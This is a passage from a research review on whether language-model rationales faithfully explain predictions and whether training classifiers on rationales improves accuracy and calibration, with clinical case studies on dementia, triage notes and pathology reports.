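To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the chosen words and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They compared the models' rationales with two attribution methods. Gradient×Input multiplies each word's numerical representation by its gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the output score back through the layers. Masking the first few words from the models' rationales generally reduced this preference more than masking the words that either method ranked highest. It also reduced the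 preference at least as much as masking the words chosen by human annotators.

However, the comparison favours the rationales. The words the models copied have no ranking, so the researchers ordered them by searching for the ones whose removal had the largest effect. They did not do this for the attribution methods. When they masked the copied words in random order, the effect was weaker. The study therefore shows that the rationales contain words that matter, but not that they are more faithful than the attributions.

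The attribution methods often gave the most weight to tokens such as the marker that opens a text. On the news articles, they also picked out dates and the names of news agencies. People would not give dates or agency names as reasons, but a classifier may well depend on them, like the program that recognised atheists' posts by their message headers. But the model needs the opening marker to process any text, so a high attribution to it may be correct without explaining why a particular article received its label.

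We can learn little about free-text rationales from these results. The rationale "The patient still has a fever" claims that the fever persists, and masking the word "fever" does not test that claim. At most, the study suggests that models can often identify influential words when asked to copy them. It covers only correct answers, so it leaves out the errors that a rationale might help a reader catch.

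### Is the measurement itself correct?

CC-SHAP assumes that Shapley values show what the model relied on. But it computes these values by running the model on fragments of text, which the model may process differently from whole sentences. NeuroFaith depends on its concept vectors and its readings of hidden states.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested such readings on six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country. Using hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes produced the right answer 38 per cent of the time. The same model got 64 per cent right when given only the original text and the question. For Ministral 8B, the figures were 27 and 68 per cent. A correct reading therefore need not reveal anything beyond the input text. When the model doing the reading had learned facts that the model under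 study had not, its answers often came from its own training.

Li and colleagues did not test NeuroFaith, but its two-fact questions could have the same problem. For the question about *Persona*, NeuroFaith reads the hidden states at the film's title. If the model interpreting those states recovers only the title, it could add Bergman's name from its own knowledge. The rationale would probably name Bergman too, so the interpretation and the rationale would agree even if the original model had linked the film directly to Sweden. NeuroFaith's classification test avoids this because it changes the hidden states and measures the effect on the label.

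Readings can also miss information that is in the hidden states. For 15 to 20 per cent of correct answers, the rationale named the right person but the readings did not. Bhan and colleagues call this the "explainer parrot" pattern, in which the model writes the expected explanation without having reasoned that way. But the hidden states may have contained the name in a form that Patchscopes did not decode.

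Testing models whose reasons are known can show which side is wrong. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, when asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, an ordinary model answers two, and so does a model given the false information that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture. A sound measure should score a rationale higher for the model whose reasons the rationale describes.

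They tested seven measures in this way, including CC-SHAP, simulatability and the insertion test, on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. All seven often did no better than random guessing, though measures with continuous scores did better than those with a yes-or-no result. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied the false facts in the prompt and constructed the rationales themselves, so the results may not predict how well the measures work on a model's own rationales. But a measure that fails when the reason is known gives little ground for calling a rationale unfaithful.

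If a rationale cites the fever and the Shapley values attribute the label to the word "but", either could be wrong. Replacing "but" with "and" would help to decide which. If the label changes, the rationale has left out a real influence. If the label stays the same, there is more reason to doubt the Shapley values.

### Closed models

CC-SHAP needs many runs of the model and the probabilities of its outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank used only open models, partly because companies that sell access to closed ones often withhold these probabilities and charge for every run. NeuroFaith also needs access to the model's internals to read and alter its hidden states. Neither method can therefore be used on most deployed systems unless the developer runs the tests. Testing an open model instead would not help, because the result would apply only to that model.

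A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could use either method. Chen, Ruan and colleagues' system for assessing patients before surgery is built on Llama-3, so its hidden states can be inspected. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes for a short example, so it would be more practical for auditing a sample of cases than for checking every patient's rationale.

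## Does training on rationales make classifiers more accurate?

Developers often train classifiers on rationales to make their labels more accurate, whether or not anyone will read the rationales. Fine-tuning on rationales has raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on arithmetic and by a few points on some other tasks, but has lowered it on many ordinary classification tasks.

### The training recipes

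Fine-tuning reduces a loss, which is large when the model gives the target text a low probability. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the loss for that label is −log 0.8, or 0.22. At a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92. The table shows the loss for one training example with input x, label y and rationale r.

| Recipe | Loss for one example |
|---|---|
| Label-only | −log p(y ∣ x) |
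| Rationale-first | −log p(r ∣ x) − log p(y ∣ x, r) |
| Label-first | −log p(y ∣ x) − log p(r ∣ x, y) |
| Two tasks | −log p(y ∣ x) − λ log p(r ∣ x) |

Label-first and two-task training keep the loss term from label-only training and add one for the rationale. A rationale-first model learns to predict the label from a rationale in the training data, but in use it has to rely on one it generates. If that rationale is wrong, the label may be wrong too.

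*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two-task method in the table. The model learns to write either the label or the rationale, depending on a prefix added to the input, and λ is the weight given to the rationale task. After training, the model can write the label alone, which saves time. PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, wrote the rationales used to train the far smaller T5-Base. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two sets of sentence pairs (e-SNLI and the deliberately difficult ANLI), a set of commonsense questions and a set of arithmetic problems.

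| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Rationale-first | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Two tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Rationales did little to improve accuracy when the model was trained to write them before the label, but the same rationales improved accuracy on every dataset when writing them was a separate task. Training on both tasks with an eighth of the e-SNLI examples also gave higher accuracy than training on labels alone with all of them. Rationales from a smaller model with 20 billion parameters still improved accuracy, but by less.

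### What the writer of the rationale knows

Paying people to write rationales is expensive, so these researchers mostly used rationales generated by larger models. PaLM generated its rationales without access to the correct label, so where the training labels came from people, some rationales may have supported a different label than the one in the example.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, avoided this conflict by filtering. They gave GPT-3.5 up to ten attempts at each item, also without providing the label, and kept only rationales that led to the correct answer. This excludes items that GPT-3.5 could not solve and can keep poor reasoning that happened to end in the right answer.

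A model that is given the correct label can write a rationale for every item, and its rationales may be better. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) reports that a model with the label in its input wrote much better rationales than one that had to produce both the label and the rationale. The second model often wrote nonsense with repeated words, even when its label was correct.

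However, a model that is given the correct label only has to justify it. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the correct labels and asked it for rationales. When the question was whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would probably throw a baseball faster, the rationale began "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength". A model trained on such text to write its rationale before its label has to give its answer in the opening words, before it has written any reasoning.

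### Moving and scrambling the rationale

Wadhwa and colleagues used these rationales to train three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They tried both orders, then repeated the training with the words of each rationale scrambled. The table gives the three models' average accuracy in per cent.

| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
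|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then label | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Label, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Scrambled rationale, then label | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Label, then scrambled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |

Training models to give the label before the rationale produced the best results for all three models on all three datasets. This approach kept nearly all of its advantage when the words in the rationales were scrambled, so an accuracy gain does not show that a model used the reasoning in its training rationales. Scrambling severely harmed models trained to give the rationale first, which had to write scrambled text before they could answer.

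The choice of words still mattered. Wadhwa and colleagues kept only the 15 tokens in each rationale that most influenced the label, according to a gradient-based method, and put them after the label. Accuracy was about as good as with full rationales, but when they instead used 15 words similar in meaning to the label, it was about the same as with no rationale. The useful words seem to be those that connect the question to the answer, such as "strength" and "throw" in the baseball example.

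### Eighteen tasks with the rationale first

Zhu and colleagues tested rationale-first training much more widely, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B separately on 18 datasets with 20,000 examples each. They compared this with label-only training under the same settings. The tasks included arithmetic, commonsense questions, sentiment, topics, paraphrases, sentence pairs, word meanings and finding the person a sentence refers to.

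Training on rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. It raised accuracy on two sets of science questions and on all four arithmetic sets, where the gains were more than 40 points each, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell by 9.2 points. Changing the learning rate and training length reduced that loss to 4.7 points, so the size of the loss depends partly on these settings. Using other models, prompts or rationale writers did not change the direction of the effect on the tasks that were rechecked.

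Zhu and colleagues read 100 cases in which the label-only model was right and the rationale-first model was wrong. The reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, only restated the problem in 23, and made sense but missed the point in 18. In the other 2, the conclusion did not follow from the reasoning.

Some of the errors look reasonable. One task sorts questions by topic, and the test question was "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" The model wrote that the question was about a position and chose "entity", but the dataset's label is "human being". Many people might also choose "entity". Categories in a dataset often follow conventions that a model trained only on labels can learn from thousands of examples, and a rationale based on the ordinary meaning of the words can lead a model to a different category.

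On three tasks where rationales had lowered accuracy, the researchers also replaced the rationales with blank tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to about the label-only level, so the content of the rationales caused the harm, not the longer output.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Zhu and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times with some randomness. They took the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the ten answers as the confidence.

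Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, and N is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, and makes 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 for the first group and zero for the second. The first group makes up 0.6 of all predictions, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

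Fine-tuning on labels alone can make calibration much worse. On the five tasks where rationales helped calibration most, the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.122 before fine-tuning to 0.506 after label-only training. With rationales, it fell from 0.105 to 0.059. Calibration was better with rationales than with labels alone on 12 of the 18 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that label-only training can keep reducing its loss by making the model more confident about labels it already gets right, and that a longer target makes this harder. Part of the better calibration may also come from the voting rather than the training. A rationale-first model can write ten different rationales that lead to different answers, which spreads the votes and lowers its confidence on uncertain items. Writing rationales is also much slower, at about 40 seconds per item compared with 0.12 seconds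 for the label-only model.

The gains in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97 across the tasks. A strong correlation is partly expected, because any improvement in accuracy directly reduces the ECE of an overconfident model. For example, a model whose ten votes agree on every question but which is right only 40 per cent of the time has an ECE of 0.6. The four arithmetic sets, which had very large gains on both measures, also push the correlation towards 1. The fitted line is more informative, and predicts a small reduction in ECE, of about 0.05, for a task on which accuracy doesn't change.

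### Real explanations and random words

Rationales gave much more consistent gains in *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025). The task was to rate conversations from 1 to 5 on three qualities: naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 10,000 conversations from each of six collections, with and without explanations of the ratings. Explanations improved the results for all three qualities in all six collections.

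Much of this evidence comes from test loss, which was computed only on the ratings. The loss often began to rise after one pass through the training data when models were trained without explanations, a sign of overfitting, but it stayed stable when explanations were included. Test loss can also rise because a model becomes too confident in its wrong answers, even if it makes no more mistakes. When the researchers measured error size after one pass, explanations improved 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception was naturalness in CoQA, a set of conversational questions and answers, where the squared error was tied and the average absolute error was slightly worse with explanations.

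Three language models also produced the ratings. Each scored every conversation with four different prompts, and the average of the 12 scores was treated as the correct answer. One of the three was another version of Mistral 7B. Good performance on these tests therefore mostly reflects how well a classifier imitates those models. However, Shah and colleagues also had 500 conversations with human ratings, and the squared error on these was lower with explanations in all 18 comparisons. This is better evidence of a real improvement, but the set included only conversations on which two experts had agreed completely, so it may leave out the hard cases.

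The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words. The table shows the squared error for naturalness (lower is better), averaged over seven test sets and multiplied by 1,000.

| Text added to the rating in training | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Random dictionary words | 16.8 |
| Random words from all the explanations | 15.4 |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 15.0 |
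| Real explanations | 12.4 |

Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words act as regularisation, making it harder for a model to memorise its training data. This can be only part of the reason. Dictionary words gave about a fifth of the benefit of real explanations, and did not help on every test set. Words picked at random from explanations of the same rating gave about half, but these carry some information about the rating, because a word such as "repetitive" will appear more often with low ratings.

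The other half of the benefit came only from real explanations, so their wording or structure seems to matter here, unlike in Wadhwa and colleagues' label-first results. Explanations of how confident a model was in its rating worked about as well as explanations of the reasons for the rating.

Shah and colleagues also found that training with explanations made the model's predictions less certain in its later layers but usually more certain in the final one. They interpret this as more thorough deliberation, which is generous, because a model trained to write long explanations may have more varied signals in those layers for other reasons.

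### Rationales in the prompt

Rationales can also improve labels without any training. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put six worked examples in each prompt and varied the rationales given with them. They tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Only two of the datasets have human rationales.

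| Task | No rationales | Human | Model's own | From GPT-4o-mini | From o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Sarcasm | 58.7 | – | 55.6 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 67.1 | – | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgement | 61.9 | – | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K | 72.4 | – | 69.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that rationales often help on classification-style tasks. The gains were large for spotting sarcasm and for judging whether logical expressions are true. On ECQA and e-SNLI, the best rationales added less than one point, and o3-mini's rationales lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by more than 11 points. The prompts with rationales also asked the model to explain its answer, so some of the gain may come from the model's own reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning alone, with no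 examples, gave 80.6 per cent on the logical expressions.

Choosing more faithful rationales for training improved accuracy only slightly. The researchers scored the models' own rationales in two ways. One score averages three checks, including whether the model detects when important words are missing from the input. For the other, adapted from Madsen and colleagues, they edited the rationale to support a different label and checked whether the model then switched to that label. Compared with choosing rationales at random, choosing the highest-scoring ones raised accuracy by about 1 point on average with either score, while choosing the lowest-scoring ones reduced it by about 4 points.

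These averages depend heavily on GSM8K. On the other five tasks, the rationales that did worst on the switching test raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, while those that did best raised it by 1.1. Roughly half of the rationales also counted as faithful on one score but not on the other. Some mismatch was inevitable, because the researchers counted only the top quarter as faithful on the averaged score and set no such quota for the switching test.

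A more basic problem with calling these rationales faithful is that the worked examples were items the model had got wrong, and it wrote the rationales after the researchers gave it the correct label. Each rationale therefore supports an answer the model had not chosen, so it can be a good example for a prompt without explaining any decision the model made. Rationales that the model wrote for its original, wrong answers were less useful on average, even though only they could have explained why it gave those answers.

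The content of a rationale matters more in a prompt than it did in label-first training. When the researchers swapped rationales between examples from the same dataset, average accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower than with the rationales that scored highest on the averaged measure. Rationales from an unrelated dataset reduced average accuracy by 7.5 points.

### Difficulty, regularisation or order?

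Zhu and colleagues attribute their mixed results to task difficulty. Rationales helped most where label-only accuracy was low (a correlation of 0.93 in magnitude). But tasks with low label-only accuracy also have more room to improve. A task with 95 per cent accuracy can gain at most 5 points, so some correlation would appear whatever effect the rationales had. The researchers also measured difficulty by the length of model-written rationales. Length predicted the gains when Llama 2 wrote the rationales (a correlation of 0.71) but not when GPT-3.5 did (0.00).

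This account is more convincing if it is limited to tasks where the answer depends on intermediate results. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of working out how much more carpet is needed for a room 11 feet by 15 feet when the owner already has 16 square feet. A label-only model has to produce the answer in one step, whereas a rationale-first model can write down the room's area, 165, before subtracting 16. Choosing between positive and negative rarely needs a step like that. The narrower account fits the large gains on arithmetic and logical expressions.

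Regularisation best explains the stable test loss in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but it cannot explain 40-point gains on arithmetic or drops in accuracy on other tasks. Extra text alone also seems to help little. In Zhu and colleagues' test, blank tokens only brought accuracy back to the level reached by training on labels alone. Meaningless tokens before the label did help GPT-2 in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments, but never as much as real rationales.

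The order of the output explains the losses better. When a model writes its rationale first, the rationale can lead to a wrong label, as most of the 100 errors suggest. This cannot happen if the model writes the label first or learns labels and rationales as separate tasks. The explanation also fits Hsieh and colleagues' finding that the same rationales helped more as a separate task. Shah and colleagues do not state which order they used, but their random words would probably have made the model much less accurate if it had written them before the rating.

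Rationale-first training beat label-only training for every model and dataset that Wadhwa and colleagues tried, so the order of rationale and label does not fully explain the results either. Repeating Zhu and colleagues' 18 tasks with label-first targets would help separate the effect of order from the effect of the task. The dementia experiment compares the two orders on clinical material, and Nguyen and colleagues report gains from rationales on medical conversations.

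For sorting text into a few fixed categories, label-first or two-task training is safer, because a bad rationale then cannot make the label wrong. Anyone who reports a gain in accuracy should also train a model on scrambled rationales. If that model is just as accurate, the gain is real but is not evidence that the classifier follows the reasoning it writes.

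## Does training on rationales help with clinical records and notes?

Clinical studies disagree about whether training on rationales makes a classifier more accurate. This training made models much worse at predicting dementia from medical histories, but somewhat better at sorting triage nurses' notes. Whether the label or the rationale comes first may explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also differ in other ways.

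### Predicting dementia from coded histories

*Supervised Fine-tuning with Synthetic Rationale Data Hurts Real-World Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 42,566 people in UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. Of these, 8,802 later developed Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. The other 33,764 were controls of the same sex and similar age without such a diagnosis. The models had to predict whether a diagnosis would follow within five years. The researchers deleted everything from the year before a diagnosis so that the models could not infer it from the tests leading up to it.

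Each input is a list of diagnostic codes, cognitive test results and lifestyle factors written out as text, with the person's age at each entry. One man's history includes epilepsy at 62.3 and cerebrovascular disease at 73.1. There are 1,167 possible entries, but the average history has fewer than 18. The results may therefore not carry over to ordinary clinical prose such as doctors' notes, which give more detail about each problem.

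GPT-5.4 wrote the rationales. It received each history with the correct answer and had to explain, in six to eight sentences, why that answer was medically plausible. In another version, it explained the answer in three steps. Its instructions allowed it to use only evidence from the record.

The researchers then fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They varied the training target, the number of training examples (from 1,533 to 15,323), the learning rate and the method of choosing each output token. They tested the resulting 504 configurations on the same 853 people.

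| Training target | Mean ROC-AUC | Best ROC-AUC | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.332 |
| Free rationale, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 | 0.284 |
| Three-step rationale, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 | 0.291 |

The best configuration with rationales did worse than the median label-only configuration, which scored 0.755. The gap widened with more training data. From the smallest training set to the largest, the average score rose from 0.707 to 0.771 with labels alone, by 0.030 with free rationales, and hardly at all with three-step rationales. Qwen3-8B, the model designed for reasoning, outperformed the other model when both were trained on labels alone but did worse than it when both were trained on rationales.

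Su and colleagues report P values as small as 10⁻⁵⁷. These exaggerate the certainty because the 504 configurations come from only 72 trained models, each run in seven ways, and were all tested on the same cases. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The best free-rationale model raised 86 false alarms and missed 112 future cases, while the best label-only model raised 26 and missed 98. The label-only model gave much higher scores to people with delirium, Parkinson's disease or cerebrovascular disease. The free-rationale model responded to some of the same conditions, but also to corneal disorders, lung disease and duodenal ulcers, which are signs of poor health in general.

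In some of the cases it missed, the free-rationale model's rationales mentioned diabetes, depression and poor cognitive test results, but discounted them because the history contained no dementia code. No history in the study contains one, because those codes define the outcome and the records stop before it, so this reason, though it sounds sensible, cannot distinguish patients who later receive a dementia code from those who don't.

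### Were the rationales simply bad?

A clinical expert rated a sample of GPT-5.4's rationales for logic, medical correctness, relevance to dementia and use of the record. The averages ranged from 7.00 to 8.67, apparently out of 10. Su and colleagues conclude that poor rationales cannot explain the loss, but one person's ratings are weak evidence for that. The ratings also measure plausibility and groundedness, so a rationale can score well while citing conditions that are just as common among the controls.

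The researchers also put five worked examples with rationales into the prompts of models not trained on the task. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.648, compared with 0.563 when the models reasoned without examples and 0.552 when they gave only a probability. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the rationales contain useful information, but they did not test the same five histories and answers without the rationales, a control that Dhaini and colleagues included on other tasks. The examples may have helped mainly by showing what a high-risk answer looks like. Qwen3-8B never gave a probability above 0.35 without the examples, but gave probabilities as high as 0.85 with them.

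Su and colleagues propose that training on rationales harms this task because a plausible explanation and a good prediction need different evidence. Suppose that 60 per cent of future dementia patients and 50 per cent of controls have high blood pressure, while 4 per cent of the patients and 0.5 per cent of the controls have had delirium. Delirium is far more informative, since it is eight times as common in patients as in controls, while high blood pressure is only 1.2 times as common. However, someone writing rationales for dementia labels will find high blood pressure in 15 times as many patient histories as delirium. A model trained to imitate those rationales therefore gets much more practice at citing the weaker evidence.

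They add that with a rationale of 50 to 150 tokens, the label makes up less than 2 per cent of the text the model learns to write, so most of the training goes into reproducing the rationale.

### Rationales written with the answer in view

The harm may also come from the order of the target, since all the rationales in the 504 configurations came before the label. GPT-5.4 had the answer when it wrote the rationales, and they lead to it, so a model can learn during training to predict the label from the rationale without learning which histories end in dementia. In use, the trained model has to write the rationale without having the answer. If this is the main cause, putting the same rationales after the label should remove most of the harm, even though the label would still be the same small share of the target. None of the 504 configurations tested this.

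Rationale-first training can still help when the writer of the rationales knows the answers. Wadhwa and colleagues also provided the correct labels, and their rationale-first models beat label-only models on commonsense questions. A small model may be able to write a roughly correct rationale about who throws a baseball faster, but nobody can reliably write a correct one about who will develop dementia, because a patient's history leaves the outcome uncertain.

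Part of the loss could also come from ROC-AUC, which rewards graded scores. A model that has just written a paragraph in favour of dementia will probably give dementia a probability near 1, even if the evidence was weak. Averaging its scores over several rationales for the same history would make them more graded and show how much of the loss this explains.

Su and colleagues also tested a second outcome, heart disease or stroke within five years, using Qwen3-8B and 1,533 training histories. ROC-AUC was 0.669 with labels alone and 0.632 with the rationale first. F1 was higher with the rationale first (0.181 against 0.056) because that model identified about 21 of the 171 future cases, while the label-only model identified about 5. The difference in F1 overstates the advantage of rationales, because the label-only model could find more cases with a lower threshold for a positive answer, but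 changing the threshold would not improve the rationale-first model's poorer ranking. The test also used only one training run for each target.

### Highlighted passages or more reports?

Besides lowering accuracy, rationales take time if people have to write or mark them. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, asked whether specialists should explain existing labels or label more documents. Their classifiers sorted pathology reports by where in the body the cancer could have started, with 69 possible sites. The data, from three American cancer registries, consisted of 128,649 reports and 99,125 extractive rationales, which specialists had highlighted while checking automatic labels.

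The researchers turned each highlighted passage into an extra training example with the same label as its report. They trained control classifiers on the same number of extra reports instead. None of the classifiers wrote rationales, so whether a rationale comes before or after the label is not relevant here. The table gives results for the standard version of Clinical Longformer, a model for long medical texts, and for a version with an added component that attends to phrases.

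| Training data | Accuracy, standard | Macro-F1, standard | Accuracy, phrases | Macro-F1, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| The same plus 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| The same plus 96,679 other reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Extra reports helped more than highlights in every column. This is unsurprising, since the extra reports describe new tumours, while the highlights repeat passages the classifier has already seen. The highlights averaged about 14 words, compared with almost 600 for a training report, but with the phrase component they still produced about 70 per cent of the macro-F1 gain from the extra reports.

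The researchers tried to keep only the better highlights by measuring sufficiency, which compares the classifier's confidence in its label when it reads the full report with its confidence when it reads only the highlight:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(label ∣ report) − p(label ∣ highlight))

If the classifier gives a label a probability of 0.9 from the report and 0.6 from the highlight, sufficiency is 0.7. Removing highlights with sufficiency below 0.2 raised the standard model's macro-F1 to 0.586. With a stricter cut-off of 0.817, the standard model scored 0.580. The phrase model scored 0.610 with that cut-off, which was worse than with no filtering. So highlights that are enough for a classifier to reach its label are not necessarily the best ones to train on.

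Small numbers of highlights did not work as well as large ones. When Metzner and colleagues added 100, 500 or 1,000 highlights for ten common cancers, the effects on those cancers followed no clear pattern, and overall performance generally fell. They recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. However, they compared equal numbers of highlights and newly labelled reports. A fair test of how to spend a specialist's time would compare equal hours of work, because marking a sentence in a report the specialist has just read may take much less time than reading and labelling a new report.

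### Sorting triage notes

*Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest gains from free-text rationales. Nurses at a Canadian telephone service had written notes on their calls, chosen one of 12 recommendations and given a reason. The recommendations ranged from care at home to going to an emergency department immediately. The training set had 170,695 notes. The researchers relied on macro-F1 because the most common recommendation had 33,633 training examples and the rarest had 239.

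Their method adds a stage to the two-task training of Hsieh and colleagues. A T5 model first learns only to write rationales from notes. It then learns to predict the label and, when a separate prompt gives it a label, to write the rationale. At first that prompt contains the correct label. As training goes on, the researchers replace it more often with the model's own prediction, up to 90 per cent of the time, because the model will have to explain its own labels in use.

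| Model | Label only | Two tasks | Reason2Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small (77 million parameters) | 52.7 | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| T5-Base (250 million) | 57.1 | 54.5 | 59.9 |
| T5-Large (800 million) | 56.9 | 59.4 | 60.6 |

The figures are macro-F1 in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The new method gained about 3 points over label-only training at each size. The gains for the two smaller models are well outside the variation between runs, but the gain for T5-Large is within it, because that model's label-only scores had a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Ordinary two-task training, which also uses rationales, helped only the largest model.

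When the researchers always supplied the correct label in the rationale prompt, T5-Base scored 57.3, about the same as with no rationales. It scored 58.3 when they left out the first stage. Changing the rationale prompt can improve the labels even though the model writes its label separately and first. A likely reason is that the target rationale always supports the correct recommendation, including when the prompt contains a wrong one. The model therefore has to work out the right recommendation from the note instead of relying on the label in its prompt, which is useful practice for labelling.

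The same feature could weaken the link between rationale and label. If the model predicts home care for a child who is gasping for air, it has still been trained to write reasons for going to an emergency department. Those reasons could alert a careful nurse to the error, but they would not explain the prediction. Nevertheless, when a language model rated how well the rationales fitted the predicted labels, Reason2Decide scored higher than two-task training.

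Hasan and colleagues also varied who wrote the rationales, using T5-Small and 12 per cent of the data. Macro-F1 was 48.8 with labels alone. It was 50.1 when the second stage used rationales from a language model that knew the correct recommendation, 50.8 when it used the nurses' own reasons and 51.1 when it used the nurses' reasons rewritten as full sentences. The differences between writers are small compared with the variation between runs. All three versions used machine-written rationales in the first stage, so the experiment does not show how a model would do with the nurses' reasons alone.

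The method brought smaller benefits on two sets of biomedical questions. On PubMedQA, it raised macro-F1 by 2.8 points over label-only training for the smallest model and by less than 1 point for the others. BioASQ has only 82 test questions, too few to tell the methods apart. The researchers did not try replacing the rationales with scrambled ones on either set or on the triage notes. Some of the gain may come just from the extra training on the notes that the model gets in the first stage.

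### Depression posts and dementia tests

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*, tested whether better rationales help more, using Reddit posts from forums about mental disorders and from random forums. The posts are labeled by the kind of forum they came from, so the label is only a rough indicator of whether the writer has depression.

A large model, the teacher, predicted a label for each post and wrote a rationale. For posts about depression, it wrote ten rationales, and GPT-4o scored each from 1 to 10 on how well it used the diagnostic criteria for major depression. A smaller model then trained on the teacher's label followed by the rationale, or by the highest-scoring one where there were ten. The study tested every combination of three teachers, three smaller models and three kinds of prompt.

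Selecting the best rationale improved accuracy in 26 of the 27 combinations. With GPT-4o as the teacher and the standard prompt, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 86.6 to 91.0 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B's from 85.6 to 86.8 per cent. Some gains were negligible, such as a rise from 90.62 to 90.69 per cent for Mistral with Llama 3 70B as the teacher. In the one exception, Mistral's accuracy fell from 80.5 to 79.9 per cent.

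Selection may have improved the labels as well as the rationales. The teacher did not have the correct labels, so some of its ten attempts at a post could have wrongly found no depression. Those attempts would tend to cite fewer symptoms and get lower scores from GPT-4o, so training only on the highest-scoring attempts would remove wrong labels from the data. Selecting among rationales that all support the same label would separate the two effects.

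Song and colleagues also compare their models with the same models before training, which classified 54 to 80 per cent of the posts correctly. Their main results do not include a model trained on labels alone, so they show that training on selected rationales works better than training on unselected ones, but not that either works better than training without rationales.

Work on dementia assessment has the same gap. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Large Language Models for Clinical Alzheimer's Disease Assessment* (2026) had models reason about patients' health records before grading the severity of their dementia. It reports an improvement of up to 15 per cent in F1 over a model that had no training on the task. A speech study could have the same problem if it had a model list clues supporting each recording's known diagnosis, then trained a classifier to write such clues before its answer.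 The classifier would also learn from the diagnoses, so beating an untrained model would not show that the clues had helped.

Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026) classify dementia from the internal states of a multimodal reasoning model instead of from written rationales. They report that on two datasets their system, DeTAiL, did better than methods that rely on text-based rationales. If the result holds up, a written rationale may leave out information that the model has computed and a classifier could use. But DeTAiL also has additional trained components, which could account for some of the difference.

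### Which differences matter?

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Input | Who wrote the rationale | Did the writer know the label? | Position of the rationale | Label-only comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | coded histories | GPT-5.4 | yes | before the label | yes |
| Metzner and colleagues | pathology reports | registry specialists | yes | separate example | yes |
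| Hasan and colleagues | triage notes | language model or nurses | yes | separate task | yes |
| Song and colleagues | Reddit posts | three language models | no | after the label | not in the main results |

The order of the rationale and label may explain why the results differ. The dementia models did worse than models trained only on labels when they had to write a rationale before the label, whereas the triage model predicts its label without first writing a rationale. But the two studies also used different inputs, models and amounts of data, so comparing them can't show the effect of order alone. Wadhwa and colleagues provide better evidence from outside medicine, because they changed the order and kept the rationales the same. In another medical study, Nguyen and colleagues reported gains on Vietnamese medical conversations.

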